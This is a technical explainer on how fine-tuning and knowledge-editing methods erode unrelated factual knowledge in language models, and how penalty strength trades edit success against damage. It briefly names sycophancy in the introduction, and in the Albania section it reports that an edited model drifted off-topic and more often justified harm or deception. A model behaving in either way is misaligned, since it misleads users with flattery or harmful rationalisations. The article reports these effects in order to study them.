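# How targeted fine-tuning damages unrelated factual knowledge, and what the strength of protection changes

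## What collateral loss and protection strength are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually modify a finished model, for example by training it further to follow instructions, replacing an outdated fact, or trying to reduce its sycophancy, which means agreeing with what a user says or wants when it would otherwise have answered differently. The behaviour or fact they mean to alter is called the intended change. These modifications often have side effects. For example, a model that has become better at mathematics may fail to name a capital city that it could name before. Collateral loss is a fall in performance on knowledge or behaviour outside the intended change.

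Developers can preserve part of the old model while they fine-tune it. The protected set is the examples, weights or internal directions that a method is meant to preserve, and the protection strength is the setting that controls how strongly it preserves them. Stronger protection limits the intended change in some cases but not others, depending on how the model stores knowledge.

### How a model answers a factual question

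A model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" without looking anything up. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's activations separately. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of how the model retrieves the fact. In this account, early attention layers gather the pieces of the name onto its last token. Early MLP layers then load attributes of the person from the weights onto that token. Finally, the model uses the relation "mother tongue", carried at the end of the prompt, to select the matching attribute.

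*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version of the middle step, in which the weights leading out of an active "Michael Jordan" feature automatically add the associated facts. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents a concept.

In real models, recalling a fact can involve several layers. Hochman and colleagues replaced activations in some layers with those from a prompt about a different person, and searched for sets of layers from which they could not remove any layer without losing the right answer. Across 2,000 prompts per model, such a set averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B. The layers were often not adjacent, and one layer can be used to recall many facts. About four in five facts also had a second, longer route through other layers, though it is unclear whether the models normally use these routes.

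Researchers disagree even about which type of layer stores facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates facts in Qwen-based models more in attention than in the MLPs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a one-layer model the facts can sit in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the names, with the MLP acting only as a selector. As a result, nobody can identify the block of weights that holds a given fact and freeze it.

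### Why a change made for one purpose reaches others

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a finished model on example prompts with the answers it should give. For each batch of examples, the training procedure computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which small weight changes reduce the error fastest, and adjusts the weights in that direction. Facts absent from the batch don't affect this calculation. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. This limits which weight changes are possible, but the addition is still active when someone asks about an old fact. Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by altering weights directly, usually with a formula rather than long training.

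All of these methods run into the same crowding problem. A space with three dimensions has room for three features at right angles to one another. To fit six, a network has to let them overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the consequence for formula-based edits. After n edits, the disturbance to an unrelated fact j is

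disturbance to j = p(1, j) × δ₁ + p(2, j) × δ₂ + … + p(n, j) × δₙ

where δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own target and p(i, j) measures the overlap between the internal representations of the two facts. An edit leaves fact j alone only if p is zero, which requires the two representations to be at right angles (after a rescaling that evens out the variation in different directions). Hu and colleagues found overlap in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most pairs of facts were close to perpendicular, and closer still in larger models. One edit may therefore do very little harm to any particular fact, while the disturbances accumulate over dozens or hundreds of edits.

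### How researchers measure the loss

The simplest test of collateral loss is to ask the model closed-book questions, factual questions it must answer without consulting a document, before and after the change. Many studies use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Studies of knowledge editing report locality, the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same after an edit. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that good locality on single edits is necessary but not sufficient, because edits that each look successful can together degrade earlier edits and wider knowledge.

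Other measures use probabilities. Perplexity captures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. It is good at detecting a model that has become incoherent and poor at detecting a few missing birth dates. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's, and is zero when they are identical. For an original model with probabilities p and a changed model with probabilities q,

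KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose the original model gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, and the changed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is about 0.23, but the model still answers correctly. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tracks how close a fact is to being lost by its margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest alternative. In the example, the margin falls from 2.2 to 0.4. The model forgets the fact when the margin drops below zero.

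KL divergence may also predict collateral loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how far scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation, and for 96% in a toy image classifier. If this rule held generally, developers could predict collateral loss without a list of old knowledge to check. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another. This is weak evidence against the rule, because each comparison had only six data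 points and the losses concerned instruction-following and mathematics rather than factual knowledge. Still, it is enough to make a low KL divergence on the new task a poor substitute for testing the old facts.

The last group of measures describes a model's internal activations. Effective dimension is the number of independent directions that account for most of the variation in these activations. A common formula for it is Tr(A)² / Tr(A²), where A is the covariance matrix of the activations and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is 10 if the activations vary equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. A fall in this number is called narrowing, or compression, of representations. It is unrelated to reducing a model's file size and is not in itself a loss of knowledge.

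### What an average score conceals

If a model loses a hundred facts and gains a hundred others, its score stays the same. Averaging over several benchmarks also offsets losses on some with gains on others. In *CFA* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, the averages for four text-only models moved by less than one point, while the worst single benchmark fell by 7.2%.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count at the level of the single question. They put the same questions to a model before and after a stage of training, and record separately the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because some of the answers that go wrong were lucky guesses to begin with. Assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options.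 If its accuracy is a before training and b after, luck alone should turn this share of answers from right to wrong:

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, luck accounts for 2% of all answers changing from right to wrong (0.2 / 3 × 0.3) and another 2% changing from wrong to right. If 16% of all answers changed from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, average accuracy fell by ten points, but the counts corrected for luck are 14% lost and 4% gained.

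Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models. Two of their results for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a raw model to respond to requests, show how much can change while the average stays stable. The figures are percentages of all questions in a group, corrected for guessing.

| Question group | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained | Qwen2.5 14B, lost | Qwen2.5 14B, gained |
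|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10.8 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 6.2 | 17.8 |

Llama's overall score hardly moved, yet a quarter of the culture questions went from right to wrong. Training on worked reasoning gave a similar pattern. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 lost 29.0% of the culture questions and 11.7% of the knowledge questions, while gaining 49.2% on free-form mathematics. Narrow training data did the most damage. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost 49.9% of the culture questions and 33.8% of the knowledge questions. Small reasoning datasets left most old answers intact, with an overall loss of 3.9% in the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model.

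The group names are broader than the tasks they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. "Knowledge" combines MMLU's "global facts" and "miscellaneous" questions with an object-counting task and a reading test in which the story contains the answer. History, geography and law come under "liberal arts", where the gains matched or slightly exceeded the losses in both models above. The study is therefore strong evidence that averages hide large losses on particular kinds of question, but weaker evidence that models lose factual knowledge in general. The prompts also differed, because only those for raw models began with a few solved examples. Harmon and colleagues caution that the new model may still hold an answer counted as lost but fail to produce it when asked in that way.

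### Protection strength

Most methods of protection fit one general objective:

total loss = target loss + λ × penalty for moving the protected set

The target loss is the error on the intended change. The penalty grows as the protected set moves away from its original state. The protection strength, λ, is a number the developer chooses. When λ is zero, training is ordinary fine-tuning.

A penalty can discourage changes to weights that are important to old tasks, changes along the internal directions that old knowledge uses, or changes to the model's outputs. Output changes are typically measured as the KL divergence between the old and new models on a set of protected prompts. Penalizing weight changes is an indirect way to preserve behaviour. An output penalty targets behaviour directly, but only on the prompts in the protected set. Replay mixes old examples, or text that the old model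 generated, into the new training data, and the share of that material or how heavily it is weighted determines the strength of protection.

Some protection methods don't use λ. Freezing layers amounts to an infinite penalty on changing the weights in those layers and no penalty on the rest, so its strength is the number of frozen layers. Taking smaller steps restrains all the weights instead of a protected set.

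Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reduce forgetting in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics. A KL penalty on replayed text, with λ set to 10, gave the least forgetting, and replaying text the model had generated worked as well as replaying the original data. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. In related experiments, smaller steps reduced forgetting but made training proportionally longer.

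The form of the penalty can matter more than its strength. When Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing hardware, a KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Ordinary next-token training on replay text from another model's corpus made the drop larger than it was with no protection, possibly because the model also had to learn a second new body of text.

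### A worked example with two weights

The smallest possible model shows where a trade-off comes from. Let a single weight w start at zero. The intended change is complete when w reaches 1, but old facts depend on w too, and moving it does them damage of w². The objective is

(1 − w)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1 / (1 + λ).

| λ | Change achieved, w | Damage to old facts, w² |
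|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Here, protecting old facts always limits how much fine-tuning changes the behaviour the developer wants to change. At λ = 9, both the old facts and that behaviour stay almost the same.

Now add a second weight u, which contributes equally to the intended change but which the old facts do not use:

(1 − w − u)² + λw²

For any λ above zero, the minimum is at w = 0 and u = 1, which achieves the full change with no damage. Without protection (λ = 0), every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is equally good. Gradient descent from zero moves both weights at the same rate, because the target error responds equally to both, and stops at w = u = 0.5 with damage of 0.25. This damage was avoidable, since u alone could have made the full change, but the unprotected loss doesn't penalize using w. A trade-off exists only where the intended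 change can't be made without altering something the old facts also depend on.

A very small λ has the same ideal endpoint as a large one, but training reaches it slowly. The weights first rise quickly to about 0.5 each, then w shrinks at a rate proportional to λ, so a developer who stops early keeps much of the damage. The trade-off returns if the penalty doesn't distinguish the weight that old facts use from the one they don't. With the uniform penalty λ(w² + u²), for example, the solution is w = u = 1 / (2 + λ), which for λ = 1 gives two thirds of the change with damage of about 0.11.

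Marek and colleagues observed both situations when they fine-tuned small language models, pretrained on English and Spanish, on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, and changing λ improved one language while making the other worse.

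### When local training has distant effects

Spillover can extend well beyond facts. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, cites a case in which fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds made it adopt a nineteenth-century persona on questions unrelated to birds. The paper proves that effects of this general kind are unavoidable under certain conditions.

Every output of a model has a gradient, which records how it would respond to a small change in each weight. The gradients of the fine-tuning examples together span a subspace, the fine-tuning tangent space, and ordinary gradient descent stays close to it as long as the weights move little. The theory then considers steps of unit length inside this subspace and their average squared effect on outputs elsewhere. The smallest such effect, over all directions in the subspace, is the tangent-space overlap,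 γ². Spillover is half the average squared change in outputs on the other prompts. With outputs at their ordinary scale, the theorem states that

spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

where r is the size of the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the greatest sensitivity of their outputs to the weights, and c is a constant.

Removing an error of size r requires moving the weights by at least about r / 2σ. Nearly all of that movement lies inside the tangent space, so each unit of it shifts the other outputs by at least γ.

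The formula (γr/σ)² gives the exact damage in the two-weight example. The training output is w + u, whose gradient (1, 1) has length √2, so σ = √2 and r = 1. A unit step along this gradient moves w by 1/√2, so γ² = ½. The formula therefore gives 0.25, the same damage that unprotected training caused.

The proof covers only squared error, gradient descent that fits the examples completely, and weight movements small enough that the gradients stay nearly constant. The number of examples must also be small. γ² is the smallest effect over all directions in the subspace, so the guarantee weakens as more examples enlarge that subspace.

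Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with two populations of inputs, fine-tuning on 32 examples from one and measuring changes on the other. Average spillover in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when the populations shared none of their six underlying directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a small attention network, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Distance between the inputs did not prevent spillover, and in one series spillover grew as the second population moved further away. A penalty on total weight movement reduced movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover, much as it does under the even-handed penalty in the two-weight case.

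Protection may still be effective, because a penalty on old outputs adds gradients from the old prompts, which can move the weights out of the subspace that the theorem assumes. Awasthi and colleagues recommend methods that control the direction of an update as well as its size, and they leave confirmation in real language models to further work.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's output without making it lose a fact, because a fact with a large margin can withstand a good deal of spillover. When Su and Zhang fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, a simple linear model closely predicted how small weight changes affected margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of actual forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they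 had checked the linear model. They also found an upper limit on the chance of forgetting that held in all 112 of their test conditions, but it applies only to facts whose sensitivity to the weights changed little during training compared with their distance from being lost.

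## Writing new facts into the weights: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and FisherEdit

In knowledge editing, the intended change can be as small as a single fact, such as which football club Lionel Messi plays for. Several editing methods compute the weight change with a formula that includes the protection strength λ, so we can work out exactly what stronger protection does for a single layer.

Early editors such as KnowledgeEditor (2021) trained a second network to predict the weight change. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues replaced that network with a direct calculation. Their first method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one fact in one layer. Their second, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), writes batches of facts and spreads them over several layers. Newer methods outperform both, but many, including AlphaEdit and FisherEdit, still build on MEMIT's calculation.

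### A layer as a store of keys and values

The calculation concerns W, the last weight matrix in an MLP layer. W multiplies one list of numbers, the key k, to produce another, the value v, so Wk = v. The editing methods read the key at the last token of the subject's name. In the Messi example, the key identifies Messi, and the value pushes the model towards "FC Barcelona".

Meng and colleagues chose this location through causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name until the model no longer predicted the answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time and recorded how much of the answer's probability came back. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the procedure on newer models and again found a strong effect in the early and middle MLP layers, usually at the last token of the name. Tracing is only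 a rough guide to where an edit will work. In one small model, the effect peaked at the first token of the name, but edits at the last token succeeded more often.

An edit has four steps:

1. The editor runs the prompt through the model and reads the key k.
2. With all weights fixed, it searches by gradient descent for a value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Miami". A KL penalty usually limits how much v* changes the model's other predictions about Messi.
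3. It computes the residual r = v* − Wk, which is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the value it produces now.
4. It solves for a weight change ΔW that turns the key into the residual, so that ΔW k ≈ r.

The edit only has to change this layer's output enough to make the new answer more likely than the old one. The method can therefore work without finding and deleting the old fact, even though recall runs through several layers.

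### MEMIT's update

Very many matrices satisfy ΔW k = r, and they differ in what they do to other keys. MEMIT chooses among them by penalizing changes to the layer's outputs for old keys, which it samples by running ordinary text through the model. If K holds the new keys as columns and R the matching residuals, MEMIT minimizes

‖ΔW K − R‖² + λ × (average of ‖ΔW k₀‖² over old keys k₀)

This is the general objective for protection, with the layer's outputs for old keys as the protected set. The average in the second term depends on the old keys only through a matrix C, the average of k₀k₀ᵀ. C records how strongly the old keys use each direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW(λC + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and therefore

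ΔW = R Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

For a single edit, the formula simplifies to

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k

The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which keys the edit affects and in what proportion. For a single edit, λ appears only in the denominator, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. ROME requires the layer to produce the new value exactly, which corresponds to letting λ go to zero.

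### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose keys have two coordinates. The new key is k = (0.707, 0.707), halfway between the axes, and the old keys, including (1, 0), lie along the first axis. The edit should give the new key its full residual and leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged.

First let C be the identity matrix, which protects both axes equally even though the old keys use only one. Then C⁻¹k = k and s = 1. With λ = 1, the update is r × (0.354, 0.354). Multiplying it by the new key gives 0.5r, so the edit writes half of the residual. Multiplying it by the old key gives 0.35r, which is a large disturbance.

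If C is instead diag(1, 0.01), the old keys hardly use the second axis. C⁻¹k becomes (0.707, 70.7), s rises to 50.5, and the update becomes r × (0.014, 1.373), which is almost entirely along the second axis.

| C | λ | Share of the residual written | Shift of the old key, as a share of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| diag(1, 0.01) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.014 |
| diag(1, 0.01) | 50.5 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

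Raising λ from 1 to 50.5 halves both the damage and the edit. The ratio of damage to edit, which is the overlap p in Hu and colleagues' formula, stays at 0.014 for any λ, or at 0.71 with the identity matrix. Since changing λ doesn't change this ratio, a developer who wants less damage from a single edit of the same size has to describe the old knowledge more accurately.

### Accuracy against editability

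Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, start from the gap between the residual an editor plans and the part that reaches the weights. They prove that for a single edit the written share is

β = ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ measures how freely the constraints let the new key change. In the notation above ρ is s/λ, so it is 1 in the first row of the table and 50.5 in the second.

But ρ varies from fact to fact, so a single λ holds some facts almost in place and barely restrains others. Liu and colleagues measured ρ for 500 edit requests from each of two standard datasets. In zsRE, a set of questions and answers, the 95th percentile was 48.9 times the 5th. In CounterFact, which replaces true statements with false ones, the ratio was between four and five.

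Their name for this problem is a trade-off between accuracy and editability. Accuracy here means how well the target value v* expresses the new fact, and editability means how well the constrained update can realize it. Suppose that a fact needs a written change of at least m to take effect, and that the unwritten remainder may be at most b. The planned residual must then satisfy

m / β ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ b / (1 − β)

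If β is less than m / (m + b), no residual meets both conditions. With m = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, β must be at least two thirds. In the first row of the table, β is too small for any target value to work. In the second row, any residual between about 1.02 and 25.8 meets both conditions.

An editor could compensate for a small β by planning a larger residual r. In the first row, doubling r would write the full change, but it would also double the shift of the old key to 0.71, exactly the damage without protection. Planning a larger residual can therefore cancel the protection even if λ stays the same.

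MetaKE chooses the target v* while simulating the weight update. It scores the simulated model on the new fact and on unrelated prompts, and uses the scores to adjust v*. Computing the exact gradient would be slow, so MetaKE approximates it. The approximate gradient pointed broadly the same way as the exact one in 96 of the 100 edits checked. Liu and colleagues report a better balance than earlier methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Their proof covers one edit with fixed keys. In a batch, the edits interact, and a matrix replaces the single share β.

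### Why further edits make λ matter more

A second edit, with key (0.707, −0.707) and residual r₂, leaves no free direction in the two-dimensional example. The old key (1, 0) now equals 0.707 times the first edit's key plus 0.707 times the second's, so any matrix that writes both edits in full must shift the old output by 0.707(r₁ + r₂).

With C = diag(1, 0.01) and λ = 1, MEMIT's formula only partly protects the old key and only partly makes the edits. It shifts the old key by 0.35(r₁ + r₂), and each new key gets about 75% of its own residual minus 25% of the other's. Raising λ to 10 reduces the shift to 0.06(r₁ + r₂), but each new key gets only half of its own residual minus 41% of the other's. λ now changes the direction of the update as well as its size, and stronger protection makes the edits less accurate, which a better C can't prevent.

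Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they don't fill up after two edits. But old knowledge already occupies many of those dimensions. Methods built for successive edits also usually add the keys of earlier edits to the protected set, so each batch leaves less room for the next.

Editing several layers adds another difficulty. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FisherEdit* that edits in earlier layers change the activations that later edited layers receive. The old keys therefore drift, and a matrix C computed from the original model describes them less accurately.

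### AlphaEdit's hard limit

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the penalty on old keys with a hard constraint that the update must leave their outputs exactly as they were. It does this with a projection matrix P, which removes every direction from the update except those in the old keys' null space, the directions orthogonal to all the old keys. P times any old key is therefore zero.

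In practice the old keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so an exact null space would leave hardly any room for edits. AlphaEdit instead computes how much the old keys vary along each of their principal directions and allows edits only in directions where this variation doesn't exceed a threshold, τ. It also keeps an ordinary penalty on the size of the update, with its own strength λ.

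In the single-edit example, the old keys' variation is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The threshold produces three different outcomes:

- If τ lies between 0.01 and 1, P keeps only the second axis. The old key doesn't move at all. The edit writes a third of the residual at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.01.
- If τ is above 1, P removes nothing. The result is the same as with the identity matrix: half of the residual written and the old key shifted by 0.35.
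- If τ is below 0.01, P removes both axes and no edit is possible.

Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's default threshold puts it close to the second outcome. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded τ, so P was almost the identity matrix. They then switched off the projector, which gives AlphaEdit its name, and kept everything else the same. Over most of the range of λ, success on new facts and preservation of old ones hardly changed.

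The penalty on size provided most of the protection. At λ = 0.00001, successive updates grew by many orders of magnitude and the edits collapsed. At 0.0001, the updates still had large spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. Strengthening the protection from λ = 0.001 to λ = 1 made little difference. Across that range, the average of three editing scores varied by 0.8 points in Llama 3, 1.6 in Qwen2.5 and 0.4 in Olmo 3. Going from 0.001 to 1 raised the score for preserving old facts from 62.6% to 66.4% in Qwen2.5 but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.3% in Llama 3.

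Lowering τ makes the projector remove more directions. This preserves old facts better, but success on the new facts falls sharply. According to Yang and colleagues, this drop occurs because the removed directions also carry information that the edits need.

### FisherEdit's penalty on individual weights

FisherEdit keeps the terms that fit new facts and protect earlier edits, but it replaces the projector with a penalty on each weight:

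λ × Σ Fᵢⱼ × (ΔWᵢⱼ)²

Fᵢⱼ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight in row i and column j. To compute it, Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 MMLU questions through the original model, took the gradient of the error on each question with respect to each weight, and averaged the squared gradients. This average estimates the Fisher information. For small weight changes, half the penalty sum approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs, so FisherEdit penalizes changes roughly according to how much they alter those outputs.

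The approximation ignores interactions between weights. If the old keys lay along a diagonal, MEMIT's C could protect that specific direction, but separate penalties on the two weights could not. However, F can reflect how the rest of the model uses each of the layer's outputs, which C leaves out.

The importance scores are very uneven. In one layer, the top 1% of weights held 17% of the total importance in Llama 3 and 53% in Qwen2.5. Computing the scores from 50 MMLU questions instead of 1,000 reduced preservation of old facts by only about one point. The scores remained useful through 1,000 edits, after which 72% to 75% of the weights originally in the top tenth by importance were still there. Recomputing the scores after every batch brought no improvement.

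Yang and colleagues tested all the methods on 975 CounterFact edits, applied in successive batches of about 100 without resetting the model. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Method | New fact, original wording (%) | New fact, reworded (%) | Neighbouring facts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33.8 | 36.5 | 68.2 |
| MEMIT | 48.0 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

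Each score comes from comparing the probabilities of two answers. MEMIT's scores of around 50% are no better than chance, a sign that the model has collapsed. ROME preserves more neighbouring facts partly because so few of its edits succeed. The last column is a lenient test of collateral loss because it counts a neighbouring fact as preserved if the right answer is still more probable than the one the edit introduced, even if a third, wrong answer is now more probable than both.

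FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit in the last column nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the edits and repeated the test with three random seeds. The two methods then averaged 73.9% and 73.8% on neighbouring facts. FisherEdit kept its advantage on reworded questions, with 92.7% against 90.2%. The clearest gains in preservation were on RippleEdits, a test that includes other facts about the edited subject, where FisherEdit scored 42.3% against AlphaEdit's 33.4% with Olmo 3, and 51.1% against 45.7% with Mistral. Both methods still failed on about half of these facts or more.

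FisherEdit did little damage to general text prediction between 200 and 1,000 edits. Its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose 2.6%, from 10.826 to 11.110. This leaves out any damage from the first 200 edits. Perplexity rose more with AlphaEdit, whose scores also fell noticeably on HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Thousands of edits at once

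Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, tested much larger batches on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They wrote up to 10,000 zsRE facts simultaneously, and counted how often the model gave exactly the new answer and how often its answers to other questions about the same subject stayed the same. The results for Llama 2, in percent, were:

| Edits in the batch | MEMIT, new facts | MEMIT, other answers unchanged | AlphaEdit, new facts | AlphaEdit, other answers unchanged |
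|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2 | 52.8 | 98.0 | 74.4 |
| 100 | 93.2 | 30.0 | 97.6 | 64.9 |
| 1,000 | 78.7 | 27.2 | 94.0 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.1 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 2.0 |

At 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit does well on the new facts but changes nearly two thirds of the other answers about the same subjects. At 10,000 edits, it performs worse than the older method. The edits are all made at once, so the damage doesn't depend on errors building up from one batch to the next.

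MEMIT changed almost half of the related answers after a single edit. One likely reason is that MEMIT takes the key from the end of the subject's name, so different questions about Messi produce similar keys. A large new residual for one question then carries over to the others. The penalty does little to prevent this, because C averages over ordinary text, which rarely mentions any particular person.

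The edits also damaged abilities other than factual recall. Liu and colleagues tested the edited models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SST2 (deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Scores fell substantially on all three after thousands of edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit. SST2 and RTE require almost no stored facts, so losses there point to general damage. Their own editor uses a small network to replace the activations for the subject's name instead of changing the weights. With 10,000 edits, the model kept nearly all of its original scores, but the editor has to recognize the name in each prompt before it can act.

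### Ten edits and unrelated text about Albania

Collateral loss can appear long before a model collapses, in areas that benchmarks don't cover. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used ROME to make ten successive edits to Llama 3 8B. They had the original and edited models continue the same prompts, then asked another language model to describe how the two sets of texts differed. A separate model received this description and judged whether the original or the edited model had written each of a series of texts, shown one at a time, that had not been used to produce the description.

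When the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences, about 37 of 50 descriptions helped the third model tell the texts apart better than chance. The edited model often changed the subject to politics or human rights in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also answered more often in the style of a questionnaire and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

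One of the ten edits changed the answer to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Pope and colleagues suggest that the drift in subject matter spilled over from edits like this one. They did not repeat the experiment without the Tirana edit, so their explanation remains a conjecture. The drift itself is better established, because the third model detected it in texts that had not been used for the description.

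### Cases with little general loss

Park and Jo found almost no loss of general ability with the same family of methods. They adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. They tested the edited models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, SST-2 and RTE. The average score stayed within 0.5 points of the unedited model's for LLaDA and within 1.8 points for Dream.

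Failed edits do not explain this result. When the new answer was four tokens long, the basic method succeeded on only 27% of facts in LLaDA, because it prepared the edit for a fully blank answer and not for the partly filled ones that follow. When Park and Jo prepared the edit for partly filled answers too, success rose to 73% and the benchmark average stayed at its pre-editing level of 76.3%.

The number of edits is a more plausible explanation than the type of model. Each test used 200 facts, whereas the severe losses in Llama 2 and Mistral came after thousands. Five of the six benchmarks also test language skills, and an average over them could miss a few hundred lost facts. The study shows that a modest batch of MEMIT edits need not damage a model's general performance. This is consistent with the evidence on large batches and with a drift that appears only in free text.

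*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the loss over a much longer series of edits by storing new facts outside the layers' weights. Some recent models have a separate memory that holds a vector for each short sequence of tokens, and they look up the matching vectors as they process text. EngramEdit changes only these vectors. A vector is used only when its sequence occurs in the text, so most unrelated prompts don't use the edited vectors.

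Several facts can still share a vector, and the method therefore needs protection of its own. Its update has almost the same form as MEMIT's:

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

Here B contains the changes that the new facts require, A records which wordings use which vectors, and Λ holds a separate protection strength for each vector. Short or common sequences get a larger penalty because more unrelated text depends on them.

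After 5,000 successive CounterFact edits, the edited model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The largest decline was on MRPC, a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. After 2,000 edits, the model passed 85.2% of the checks on unrelated facts, compared with 86.8% before editing. Much of this protection comes from where the edits are made. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the vectors at the end of the subject's name directly, without the special penalty, the model also scored 85.2%. But only 59.1% of those edits still worked when the prompt was reworded, compared with 97.0% for EngramEdit.

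The zsRE results from the same study show that locality scores can rise even when editing changes answers to unrelated questions. Several competing editors scored higher on these questions than the original model, partly because they corrected some of its wrong answers.

### Later fine-tuning can erase the edits

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, which can damage the newly added facts along with the model's other knowledge. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 set-ups, fine-tuning edited models on commonsense questions or on questions that combine several facts.

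The losses ranged from negligible to severe. For 1,000 zsRE facts written into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA. In GPT-J, fine-tuning undid 25.3% of the successful edits from a batch of 10,000. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a GPT-J model with 1,000 MEMIT edits, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.7%.

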